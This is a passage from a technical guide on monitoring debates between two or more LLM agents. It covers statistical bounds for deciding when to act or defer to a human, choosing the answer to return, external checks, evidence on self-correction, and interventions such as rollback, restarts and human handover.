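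### Comparing an exchange with similar past exchanges

*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to be applied after every round. It estimates how often similar past exchanges reached the right answer, subtracts a margin for uncertainty, and acts only if the result is still high enough.

The harness first records many debates on questions with known answers. It summarises each round with two numbers, the highest average probability that the agents give to any option and its lead over the next option. In a live exchange, the monitor computes the same two numbers and looks up the *k* recorded exchanges that were closest to them in the same round. It then calculates

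*L* = share of these that were right − allowance for dissimilarity − √(log(*m* / δ) / (2*k*))

The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed share is likely to exceed the true average. δ is the accepted probability that the bound fails, and *m* is the number of times the monitor checks.

Suppose 194 of 200 neighbours, or 97%, had the right answer, and δ is 3%. For a single look, the Hoeffding term is √(log(1 / 0.03) / 400) = 0.094, so the lower bound is about 88%. If the monitor looks after each of four rounds and tries three neighbourhood sizes each time, it makes 12 looks. The term then rises to 0.122 and the bound falls to about 85%, before any allowance for dissimilarity.

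The designer also sets a budget, the largest acceptable share of questions on which the system acts and is wrong. From a budget of 15%, the researchers reserve 3% for failure of the bound and 2% for information that the two-number summary leaves out. That leaves 10%, so the monitor acts only if *L* is at least 90%. In the example, it would let the exchange continue, and if the bound were still too low after the last round, it would defer to a human.

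Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when nearly all the neighbours were right. An exact binomial calculation, which treats the 200 exchanges as equally likely to be right, gives about 92% after the same correction for 12 looks. That would be enough to act if the dissimilarity allowance were small.

### How the method performed

The researchers used the same three models as the conformal study, with four rounds per debate and six benchmarks. The next table shows how many questions the monitor acted on under two fixed budgets, with the accuracy of those answers in brackets.

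| Benchmark | Wrong if the system accepts every final answer | Acted on, 15% budget | Acted on, 30% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 16% | 29.8% (98.0%) | 64.1% (95.2%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 8% | 74.9% (98.5%) | 84.0% (96.7%) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5% | None | 97.3% (96.1%) |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | None | 22.2% (89.5%) |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | None | None |
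| MuSR (multi-step stories) | 34% | None | None |

Few of the accepted answers were wrong, far fewer than the budget allowed. The guarantee is much weaker than these results. It limits wrong accepted answers as a share of all questions, including those the monitor defers. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, it would have allowed up to 22% of the accepted answers to be wrong, but only 2% were.

With a 10% budget, the monitor acted on no exchanges in the four benchmarks for which the paper gives results. This was unavoidable, because a 10% budget requires a bound of at least 95% and the formula cannot reach that. The largest neighbourhood has 512 exchanges, and even if all of them were right and needed no dissimilarity allowance, the Hoeffding term would lower the bound to 92.4%.

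The paper's headline results use larger budgets, chosen separately for each benchmark. On the four benchmarks where the method worked best, the budgets ranged from 22% to 38%, and Wang and colleagues report that the method used only 9–12% of each. However, they aimed to choose budgets so that the method would use no more than 10% of each, so the low usage is largely a result of that choice. Each budget was also larger than the error rate from accepting every final answer. On MMLU-Pro, the budget was 38%, while a system with no monitor would have been wrong 16% of the time.

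A plain confidence threshold can do about as well as the more complex method. One tuned to act on the same share of questions had an accuracy within half a point of that method's. The advantage of the more complex method is that the designer can state the error budget first and derive the threshold from it, which matters only if the budget is tight enough to be useful.

### The assumptions behind the bound

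The recorded and new exchanges must come from the same mix of tasks, with the same models and prompts. Rounds within an exchange can depend on each other in any way, because the method compares whole exchanges and corrects for repeated checks. Allowing this dependence is the method's main advantage over Wald's test, which adds up scores.

The dissimilarity allowance must be large enough to cover the difference between the new exchange and its neighbours. It is estimated from a smooth curve fitted to part of the recorded data. Doubling it reduced the share of questions acted on by only one to three percentage points, so the results don't depend heavily on its exact size. But the neighbours aren't always close. BIG-Bench Hard had about 960 stored exchanges under the paper's data split, so a neighbourhood of 512 covered more than half of them.

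The method also assumes that reducing a transcript to two numbers loses little information about whether the answer is right. In the tank problem, agents that are 95% sure of 7.5 minutes look the same to the monitor as agents that are 95% sure of 75. The researchers tested this assumption by adding two more numbers and found almost no difference in the region where the monitor acts. But all four numbers come from the agents' probabilities, so the test couldn't show how much information the claims and sources would have added.

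Good average results can hide poor results in some subjects. The researchers set each subject's budget at the same multiple of its error rate, which permits the most mistakes in the subjects where the agents are weakest. Law questions received a budget of 80%, and the monitor acted on 74.3% of them and was right on only 73.0% of those.

The amount of data needed is probably the greatest obstacle. On MMLU-Pro with a 15% budget, cutting the stored exchanges from 5,319 to 1,329 reduced the share acted on from 26.8% to 0.1%. Few designers will have thousands of recorded exchanges with known answers for their own task.

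### A version for smaller records

A designer with a few hundred recorded exchanges can replace the nearest neighbours with a few fixed groups and check each exchange only once, for instance after round two. The log can already be used to sort exchanges into three useful groups: those where both agents gave the current answer independently, those where one agent conceded after a new claim, and the rest. The designer counts the right answers in each group and calculates an exact binomial lower bound on that group's accuracy.

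Suppose the first group contains 300 exchanges, of which 291 were right. With a 5% chance of failure shared among the three groups, the lower bound on this group's accuracy is about 94%. If the designer requires 90%, the monitor can accept answers from this group, and it can continue the other exchanges or hand them over. The bound describes the group as a whole, so it needs no dissimilarity allowance, but it may not hold for every kind of question in the group. If only five of the 300 exchanges involved unit conversions, the 94% is weak evidence about the tank question.

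## Choosing the answer to return and checking it from outside

When an exchange ends, the harness must choose which of its answers to return. Returning the last one is simplest, but later answers aren't reliably better. Zhang tested one revision in 82 combinations of model and task, and it lowered accuracy in 39 of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it lowered accuracy in 20 of 28. Shrivastava's comparison with the highest-scoring draft also suggests that choosing the round better could help, though noise may explain much of the gap it found.

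### Ways to choose

Suppose two exchanges about the tank problem each run for four rounds. In one, the pair discovers its mistake late, and in the other it gives up the right answer.

| Rule | Answers 7.5, 7.5, 7.5, 75 | Answers 75, 75, 80, 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last | 75 | 90 |
| Return the most frequent | 7.5 | 75 |
| Return the one a judge prefers | Depends on the judge | Depends on the judge |
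| Return the last that passed a check of the units and the division | 75 | 75 |

Counting answers across rounds mostly measures how long the pair held each one. A vote means more when the answers are independent. When Huang and colleagues replicated debate on grade-school maths problems, a vote over independent answers was right 82.5% of the time with three answers and 88.2% with nine, while a debate that used nine responses reached 83.0%. A pair has only two independent first answers, which can only agree or tie. A designer who wants a vote should sample a few more answers outside the exchange.

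A judge can weigh the reasons for each answer, but in Yao and colleagues' experiments the judge did little better than chance when only one agent had started with the right answer.

When a check exists, the best default is to return the last answer that passed it. If the check is decisive, the exchange can end at the first pass. If the check covers only part of the task, later drafts may still fix other faults, and the rule discards any draft that fails the check. If no draft passes, the harness should report that instead of returning the last attempt as though it were sound.

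The harness can also keep the first answer without revising it. Zhang trained classifiers, called gates, to make this decision from features of the first answer such as its confidence and format. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder-30B on questions about cause and effect, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every gate had a separate test set. A designer should compare any gate with always revising and with never revising.

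### Learning when to stop and what to return

Most harnesses use one rule to decide when to stop and another to choose the answer. *Meta-Moderator* trains one model to do both. In the main experiments, two copies of a model debate for up to five rounds. After each round, a moderator built on the same model reads the question and the two latest responses, then either continues the debate or stops it and gives an answer.

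For training, the researchers ran debates on 500 grade-school maths problems and 500 exam questions, and saved every round as a separate example. The moderator wrote eight trial decisions for each example, and a program added up three rewards:

- one for following the output format;
- one for stopping when a debater had the right answer, or continuing when neither did;
- one for stopping and giving the right answer.

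Training then made decisions more likely if they had scored above their group's average. The program used the answer key only to calculate rewards, and the debaters received no training.

These rewards favour early stopping. Suppose each is worth one point, the right answer is on the table with probability *q*, and the moderator picks it with probability *c* when it is there. Stopping earns 1 + *q* + *qc* on average, and continuing earns 1 + (1 − *q*). Stopping is therefore better whenever

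*q* > 1 / (2 + *c*)

With *c* = 0.8, the moderator should stop once the probability passes 36%. Nothing in the reward counts what another round might add.

The table gives accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B, in percent. The two middle columns are competition and other hard maths, and StrategyQA has multi-step yes-or-no questions.

| Procedure | GSM8K | AMC | MATH500 | StrategyQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
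| One agent, step by step | 83.4 | 16.9 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Debate, then a vote | 79.0 | 25.2 | 27.8 | 66.4 | 61.8 |
| Debate, then an untrained judge | 80.0 | 25.3 | 33.6 | 63.0 | 62.0 |
| Untrained moderator | 79.8 | 19.3 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained moderator | 83.8 | 27.7 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |
| Trained, chooses the answer only | 81.8 | 24.1 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Trained, stops only; a vote chooses | 79.4 | 24.1 | 29.4 | 66.2 | 62.4 |
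| Trained, stops only; a judge chooses | 80.4 | 27.7 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |

The last three rows show results for each skill on its own. When the moderator only chose the answer, every debate lasted three rounds. Neither skill alone consistently matched the full system's gains, although stopping combined with a judge tied with the full system on AMC. On MATH500 and StrategyQA, all three partial versions did worse than the untrained moderator. One likely reason is that the moderator learned to stop when it could pick out the right answer itself, which a different judge may not be able to do.

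Training improves accuracy mostly because the moderator chooses better among the debaters' answers, not because the debates improve. On MMLU, the right answer appeared before the stop in 385 of 500 debates with the untrained moderator, which returned a wrong answer in 77 of those. With the trained moderator, the right answer appeared in only 351 debates, probably because they ended earlier, but the moderator returned a wrong answer in just 15 of them. It had 34 fewer chances to return the right answer but made 62 fewer wrong choices, a net gain of 28 questions. On one question, both debaters initially chose "friendship", the right option. The untrained moderator let them continue until one argued that no option fitted and settled on "luxury", which the moderator then returned. The trained moderator stopped earlier and returned "friendship".

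The practical case for this method is less clear. AMC has only 83 problems, so one problem is worth 1.2 points. On GSM8K, the trained system beat a single agent by 0.4 points but used about ten times as many tokens. Across the five benchmarks, it used eight to 21 times as many. A single agent could use those tokens to generate that many independent answers and vote on them, but the experiments did not include this comparison. With the stronger Qwen-2.5-14B as debaters, the gains over a vote were at most 1.2 points. A small moderator did help Qwen-3-30B debaters on MATH500, where accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 47.0% for an untrained judge.

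### What an external check can establish

A check can be completely reliable and still leave the main question open.

| Check | What a pass shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Compiling code | The code is valid in its language | Whether it does the task |
| Running tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and whether the expected results are right |
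| Recomputing arithmetic | The result follows from the numbers used | Whether these are the right numbers and the right formula |
| Formal proof | The formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement expresses the question asked |
| Retrieving a source | The source exists and supports the claim | Whether the source is right, and whether others contradict it |
| Comparing with a requirements list | The answer has the listed properties | Unlisted requirements, and usually the truth of the content |

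In the Designer and Programmer study, two pairs always produced code that compiled but never produced the right program, so code needs to be tested as well as compiled. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes test results as better grounded in a program's behaviour than a model's self-critique, but only partial evidence when the tests are incomplete.

Weak tests are more likely to let a wrong program through when the pair can keep trying. Suppose 70% of first programs are right and always pass, and a wrong program passes 20% of the time. A program that passes on the first attempt is then right with probability 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.06), or 92%. But if the pair can't solve the task and submits five different wrong programs, at least one passes with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, assuming the attempts are independent. The harness should therefore keep some tests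 hidden from the agents and run them once, on the program it is about to return.

For arithmetic, *BiVerify* (2026) combines forward and backward checks of the same answer with evidence from tools. In the tank problem, a forward check converts 3 cubic metres to 3,000 litres and divides by 40. A backward check starts from the proposed answer of 7.5 minutes. At 40 litres a minute, that delivers 300 litres, or 0.3 cubic metres, which contradicts the 3 cubic metres in the task. The backward check has to reach a number given in the task, because stopping at 300 litres would repeat the critic's circular argument.

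Formal proof is the strictest check. An agent writes a statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. This removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but the agent may have translated the question wrongly. Lean would accept a proof that 300 ÷ 40 = 7.5 even though the tank holds 3,000 litres, not 300. Someone who didn't write the proof should therefore compare the formal statement with the original task.

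Sources need two checks. A program can look up a cited document, and a failed search would have raised doubts about the invented report on school fights. If the document exists, a person or model must read it to decide whether it supports the claim. *SAFE* (2026) uses a separate language model for this, which compares each reasoning step with the supplied evidence and returns feedback when a step lacks support. The verifier can misread a passage, so the harness should store the exact passage with the verdict for a person to inspect.

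### Revising with and without outside feedback

When a check fails, the harness can pass the result back to the pair. The check would be unnecessary if the agents could find their own mistakes just as well, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether they can.

Huang and colleagues showed how much some early successes in self-correction depended on the answer key. On common-sense questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% when a program used the key to stop revision at the right answer. Without the key, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. The questions have five options, so random guessing on those the model first got wrong would have raised accuracy to about 88% if the program allowed two more tries and excluded options already used. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no convincing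 success on general tasks when prompted models supplied their own feedback. They found that correction does work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for it, and on some unusually suitable tasks.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, might have changed this. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten for that problem. The models made up to five attempts, either unaided or with a list of the items they had failed.

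| Model | First attempt | Fifth attempt, alone | Fifth attempt, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |

The models' main difficulty was knowing what to fix. When Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole checklist but not the list of failed items, its fifth attempt passed 75.8% of the time. When models received half the items as feedback, they corrected those faults but still struggled with the rest. A short list of requirements is therefore unlikely to help a pair of agents find faults that aren't on it.

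These gains overstate how much feedback can help in ordinary use, because the researchers wrote most of the checklists with the help of a reference answer, which a live harness doesn't have.

Other studies also find that unaided review adds little for strong models. *First Try Matters* (2025) found that most of the reflection in reasoning models confirms the answer they already have. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports only marginal gains from extra correction steps and suggests that these models already do much of the checking before they answer. A small net gain can also result from many corrections and new errors that nearly cancel out. In the tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of expert questions rose from 34.2% to 35.4%, as revision corrected 10.6% of all answers and made 9.3% wrong. On the easily checked satisfiability puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro went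 from 97% to 100% and made no correct answers wrong. Training may improve self-review, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports, but a designer can't assume that an off-the-shelf model has had that training.

The earlier example of models that kept wrong answers despite targeted critiques comes from *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The models could try each problem up to ten times. After each wrong attempt, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer, explained the error, and a filter removed the answer from the explanation. Claude 3.7 with extended thinking still fell short of what full use of the feedback would have achieved. Depending on the dataset, 63% to 100% of its remaining failures came from resistance to clear feedback. When Llama-4-Maverick was told only that its answer was wrong, it reached about 86% on GPQA, although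 crossing off the four options one by one would have solved every question. Models often kept returning to one or two options.

More detailed feedback can lower a model's success rate. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% of planning puzzles with the best combination of prompt and feedback, but with another prompt, its success rate fell as the feedback became more informative.

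The best current models do much better on simple rules. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a program reported every remaining violation of rules about a text's length and wording, and models had eight revisions to fix them. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%, while the average across 19 models was 55.5%. Larger models did not always do better, as Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8% and Qwen3 32B only 56.0%. Following these rules is much simpler than finding a flaw in an argument, but the program produced its feedback without a reference answer, as a live harness would have to. Before relying on a check, a designer should test whether the chosen agents can use its results.

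### When no check can settle the answer

Nobody can check a forecast until the event happens or the deadline passes, and an essay may have no single right version. The harness can still check the parts, such as the dates, quotations and calculations. It should then return the answer together with any disagreement that remains and the evidence on each side. For a forecast, the report might look like this:

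```
question:      Will the new bridge open by 1 March?
answer:        55% yes (average of the final estimates)
first answers: A 80%, B 35%
final answers: A 70%, B 40%
agreed:        construction is finished; inspection takes three weeks
disputed:      whether the inspection will start in time
for A:         contractor's notice gives a start date   source: retrieved
for B:         similar inspections have started late    source: memory
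would settle:  confirmation from the inspector
```

The average is a reasonable headline figure. Forecasts are commonly scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower scores are better. If the bridge opens on time, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.36, a mean of 0.225, while the average forecast scores 0.2025. The average forecast beats the agents' mean score by the same margin if the bridge doesn't open on time. But the average alone would hide the difference between this dispute and a case in which both agents said 55%. The first answers show how far the agents moved towards each other, and the sources show that B's case still depends on an unchecked memory. The harness can store the forecast and score it later.

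For an essay, the report should list the requirements the text meets, the objections the critic still maintains and the writer's reply to each. An unaided revision may be worth trying, since Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on the law problems in RefineBench, much more than its average gain. But a comment from the person who wants the essay is likely to help more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model resolved 70% of the problems in naturalistic examples without the user's comment and 89% with it, while a small model resolved 26% without it and 53% with it.

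## Bringing a drifting exchange back

When a check fails or an alarm goes off, the monitor should usually begin with the smallest change to the exchange that fits the symptom, because many alarms are false and a small change does less damage to a sound exchange.

### Restating the task

Restating the task is useful when a pair has begun to answer a different question. In one debate that Becker and colleagues published, three agents were told that Jan dusted the dresser more often than the fan because one of them "was easier to reach", and they had to say which. They first chose the dresser, which is right. One agent had argued that the fan was harder to reach, and in the next round the other two accepted this and changed the answer to the fan. The fan probably is harder to reach, but the task asks which is easier. If a monitor had sent the original sentence again and asked the agents to read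 it with their answer filled in, they might have noticed the switch.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance restating can recover. They split complete tasks into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per round. In one task, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses 2 every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores averaged 39% lower than when the models received the whole task at once. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong attempts.

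The researchers tried two kinds of restatement on four of the tasks:

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces listed in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| Piece by piece | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| Piece by piece, then all restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| Piece by piece, with earlier pieces restated every round | 61.8% | 65.3% |

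The final restatement recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Laban and colleagues call this method unrealistic because nobody knows in advance which message of a conversation will be the last. A monitor can still use it, because the monitor decides when the exchange ends.

The effect may differ in size for a pair that has the full task from the start, but such a pair can still rely too much on its earlier attempts. Restating the task also doesn't correct a false claim. The tank task doesn't state how many litres a cubic metre holds, so the agents can reread it and still answer 7.5 minutes. Each restatement also prompts the agents to answer again, and the new answer may be worse than the last.

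### Naming the fault

If the monitor has identified what went wrong, it can tell the agents. DRIFTPolicy, the feedback method of Becker and colleagues, adds another agent at the end of a drifting round. The added agent's prompt states that the discussion is going badly, lists common faults such as repetition and reasoning errors, and requests concise advice. The researchers compared this method with regeneration, in which the harness deletes the drifting round and reruns it once with random sampling.

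DRIFTJudge triggered the interventions. Without intervention, 90.3% of 373 MMLU-Pro debates with Llama-3.1-70B either never drifted or had recovered by round seven. The share was 92.4% with regeneration and 93.3% with feedback. Feedback therefore reduced the number of unrecovered debates from 36 to 25, the paper's headline reduction of about 31%.

The results for accuracy, with the same trigger, were less consistent. This table shows how many points of accuracy the debates lost between rounds one and seven:

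| Model | Method of deciding | No intervention | Feedback | Regeneration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Vote | 4.65 | 3.13 | 2.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Shared draft | 2.23 | 4.08 | 3.37 |
| Qwen2-7B | Vote | 3.66 | 0.80 | 4.20 |
| Qwen2-7B | Shared draft | 2.44 | 2.41 | 4.02 |

The paper reports an accuracy loss of 0.08 points for Qwen with voting and feedback. This is probably a misprint for 0.80, because the paper also shows accuracy falling from 40.21% after round one to 39.41% after round seven. The paper's claim that feedback improves weaker models by up to 3.6% seems to depend on the 0.08 figure, because 3.66 minus 0.08 is 3.58.

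Even the corrected figure overstates the benefit of feedback. Qwen's final accuracy was 39.23% without intervention and 39.41% with feedback. Accuracy fell less with feedback mainly because those debates happened to start 2.69 points lower, before any intervention could take effect. Likewise, regeneration raised Llama's final accuracy with voting by only 0.72 points, from 55.67% to 56.39%.

Intervening made the loss larger in four of the eight comparisons. Much of the variation may be noise, but false alarms could explain some of it. Most of this judge's alarms are false, so an intervention can repair many drifting rounds and still lower accuracy if it spoils even a small share of the sound ones. Feedback and regeneration added modestly to computing time, by 8.5% and 17% respectively.

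Feedback is probably safer when it cites a specific claim and the result of checking it. The monitor could write, "W2 says that 3 cubic metres are 300 litres, but the unit converter gives 3,000," which the agents can verify or dispute. If the monitor says only that the discussion is going badly, agents with a sound answer have a reason to change it but no way to judge whether they should.

### Asking for new evidence

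When the agents keep exchanging the same claims, or the answer depends on a claim from memory, the monitor should ask for the missing fact. Chang and Chang's controller ends each medical case with a list of what to find out next. For a patient with suspected dengue, the list includes recent travel, signs of bleeding, a blood count and an antigen test. Chang and Chang leave testing whether acting on such lists improves the diagnosis to later work.

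An agent without a search tool may invent a source when asked for evidence. The harness should therefore look up the source or reject any evidence it can't retrieve. If a search fails, the harness should leave the claim marked as unverified, since the fact may exist elsewhere.

### Changing how strongly the agents disagree

The same controller has two settings, which Chang and Chang call dials. One is the minimum quality of evidence. The other, contentiousness, is how hard the agents should challenge each other. The prompt tells them to challenge aggressively when contentiousness is 0.9 and to build on points of agreement when it is 0.5.

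Contentiousness starts at 0.7 if the initial evidence is good and disagreement is low, at 0.9 if the evidence is poor and disagreement is high, and at 0.8 otherwise. The controller lowers it by one step when uncertainty stops falling and by another when disagreement stops falling. With steps of 0.1, for example, it would drop from 0.9 to 0.7 if both stopped falling. The controller also raises the minimum quality of evidence when uncertainty stops falling.

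In the clinical test, holding contentiousness high lowered accuracy from 77.8% to 73.9%, and holding it low lowered accuracy to 71.8%. Removing the filter for relevant evidence lowered accuracy to 72.6%, so the filter mattered about as much as the contentiousness schedule.

In a second test, the agents rated 619 news articles for political bias on a scale from −2 to +2. Ratings averaged 0.12 from the centre under the schedule, compared with 0.31 when contentiousness stayed high and 0.26 when it stayed low. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a system that called every article neutral would get a perfect score.

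Once the exchange is running, the formula can lower contentiousness but not raise it. If two agents agree too early on a wrong answer, their disagreement stops changing, and the controller lowers contentiousness further. A monitor therefore needs its own rule for raising it. For example, when an agent concedes without a new claim, the monitor could ask the critic to look for an error in the claim on which the answer depends.

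Making the whole exchange more hostile is riskier, since Becker and colleagues found that excessive criticism often accompanied drift. Making it less contentious can help when the agents are arguing about wording. If they disagree about a fact, asking them to cooperate may just make one of them give in, so the monitor should try to check the fact first.

### Returning to the last sound answer

A rollback is suitable when the new answer fails a check that an earlier one passed. Waiting for the agents to recover is risky. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 coding tasks, each with eight successive requests. In 40–73% of the tasks, depending on the model, behaviour that had worked earlier broke, and later rounds rarely restored it. The rates may differ for a self-prompting pair, because its requirements shouldn't change during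 the exchange as they did in those conversations.

Another debate from Becker and colleagues shows how a rollback could work. Fernando's meal plan gives him three lunches and three dinners a week. The cafeteria is closed at weekends, and he eats dinner at home on Fridays. The agents had to choose the formula for the number of ways he can arrange his meals. The right option, A, is 5C3 × 4C3, where 5C3 is the number of ways to choose three days from five. The log, shortened, reads:

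| Round | Agent | Message | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mathematics specialist | Chooses three of five days for lunch and three of four for dinner | A |
| 1 | Student | Objects, then finds the calculation correct | A |
| 1 | Statistician | Agrees | A |
| 2 | Mathematics specialist | Agrees again | A |
| 2 | Student | Objects, then repeats a phrase about Friday's lunch over and over | None |
| 2 | Statistician | Reserves Friday for a lunch, then repeats the new result over and over | 4C2 × 4C3 |

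The vote after round two chose 4C2 × 4C3. The debate had no rollback, but a monitor could have applied one in four steps:

1. Compare the new answer with the permitted options. It matches none of them, so it fails.
2. Retrieve the answer from round one and check it by listing every possible week in code. There are 10 × 4 = 40, as option A predicts, while the new formula gives only 24.
3. Remove round two from the agents' prompts and restore the claim list from the end of round one. The log keeps the deleted messages.
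4. Run round two again, once.

In this case the count is enough to determine the answer, so the harness could return A and skip the last step. Regeneration is more useful when the check covers only part of the answer. Without some randomness or a changed prompt, the agents may write the same messages again.

The monitor may need to restart the exchange from a point earlier than the last correct answer. In the debate about the dresser, the misleading argument about the fan appeared in round one, while the vote was still correct, so rerunning only round two would leave that argument in the prompt. The monitor should use the claim list to find where the faulty claim first appeared and restart just before it.

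A rollback can also undo a correction. If the pair has corrected its answer from 7.5 minutes to 75 and a judge wrongly prefers the earlier answer, rolling back restores the mistake. A judge's preference alone is therefore not enough to justify a rollback.

### Restarting from a summary

If several claims are wrong, or a rollback leads to the same fault again, the monitor can start a new exchange with a clean prompt. This may work better than another restatement. In tests by Laban and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 90.9% when it saw all the pieces of a task in a fresh prompt, but 76.6% when it saw them again at the end of the old conversation, even though the second method gave it an extra attempt. The researchers advise users to have the model consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation.

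Later studies found the same weakness in other models and settings. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept only about 60% of their performance when the instructions came in pieces. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports a drop of at least 31% on maths problems, though extra training recovered 75–100% of the loss. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team tested newer models and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python tasks. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the same effect in systems that retrieve documents, but consolidating the conversation eliminated it for some retrieval methods.

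The summary itself can carry the error into the new exchange. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) compared several ways of preparing the prompt on 107 database tasks with GPT-5.4-mini:

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 56.1% |
| A faithful summary of the conversation | 53.3% |
| The user's messages only | 69.2% |
| The task, rebuilt from the user's messages, plus earlier work judged correct | 75.7% |

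The faithful summary didn't help because the summariser preserved mistakes along with everything else. In 340 summaries, it never pointed out an error by the assistant. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) report in *MT-OSC* that their method of condensing the history in the background balances cost and performance. When the researchers behind the database test rebuilt this method, it changed the prompt in only 6 of the 107 conversations and brought no clear gain.

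In the rebuilt-task method, the model that extracts the task must not see the assistant's messages. When it did, accuracy on a set of difficult maths problems fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% that the assistant reached with no intervention. Telling the extractor to ignore the assistant's reasoning didn't close the gap.

In a self-prompting pair, both agents' messages may contain the error, so neither agent should write the summary. The harness can assemble the summary instead from the stored task statement and the claims that have passed an external check.

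A restart can lose useful work. The rebuilt prompts kept only 5 of the 66 passages that the researchers traced from the assistant's earlier messages. In a customer-service test with tools, removing all the assistant's messages reduced the success rate to zero, because it also removed the results of earlier lookups. The most cautious form of restart still scored about 7 to 12 points below an untouched conversation, although these differences could be due to chance. The harness should therefore copy tool results and the current state of any files or accounts into the new prompt unchanged.

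### Replacing one agent

Replacing an agent makes sense when a fault persists in that agent, such as when the critic keeps rewriting the draft or the writer keeps rejecting a calculation that the harness has verified. Like any fresh instance, the new agent should first solve the task alone. It should then receive the checked claims and any open objections, but not the whole transcript.

A more capable model is probably the better replacement. The context-management study tested five models as the analyser that rebuilds the task and reviews earlier work. All five improved accuracy, by 12.9 to 39.9 points, but the weaker ones tended to miss faults.

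Replacing an agent also changes the pair, so the distance thresholds, concession rates and stated error rates from the old pair no longer apply. Until the designer has measured them again, the monitor should rely on external checks and the hard cap.

### Handing over to a human

The monitor should hand over disputes that no check can settle, tasks with high stakes, and any exchange that milder interventions have failed to repair. It should pause the exchange when handing it over so the agents don't use up the budget or take further actions while they wait.

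The handover to a person should include the original task, both independent first answers, the current answers, the disputed claim, the results of all checks and the interventions already tried. The person should see the task and the evidence before the agents' conclusion, since a confident joint answer could influence their judgment. Frequent false alarms may lead people to approve answers without reading them closely.

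Human review can also catch errors the monitor misses. Chang and Chang suggest periodic human audits when the judge is a weaker model. For a pair of agents, this could mean checking a random sample of accepted answers as well as those the monitor sends for review.

### Limiting repeated interventions

Becker and colleagues regenerate a round only once, and the default method in *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* allows at most three resets per conversation. For a short exchange between two agents, a stricter limit makes sense:

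- Regenerate any one round at most once.
- Don't use the same intervention twice for the same fault.
- Allow two interventions in total, including restarts and replacements.
- Count repeated rounds towards an overall limit, such as five rounds for a pair normally capped at three.

If the second intervention fails, the harness should stop the exchange and return the last answer that passed a decisive check. If no answer passed, it should hand the task to a human or report that it found no reliable answer. Nobody has tested this exact limit of two interventions, so the designer should adjust it using recorded exchanges.

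## Assembling the monitor and testing it on recorded exchanges

A designer can combine the separate checks into one monitor, which the harness runs after every complete round:

```
1 cap            last    = round CAP reached, or only the reserve is left
2 role           slip    = a message breaks its role or the template
3 requirements   valid   = the answer meets every item on the checklist
4 loops          stalled = no new claim, objection or answer this round,
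                           or the answer has returned to old values twice,
                           or its claims support only each other
5 change         changed = the answer differs from the previous round's
                 agreed  = both agents endorse the same answer
6 external       if valid and not slip
                 and (changed or agreed or stalled or last):
                     result = pass, fail or unknown
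                 else:
                     result = not run
7 decision       if result is pass: return the answer
                 if last: finish
                 if slip or not valid or result is fail:
                     intervene, or finish if no interventions are left
                 if stalled or (agreed and result is unknown): finish
                 otherwise: continue

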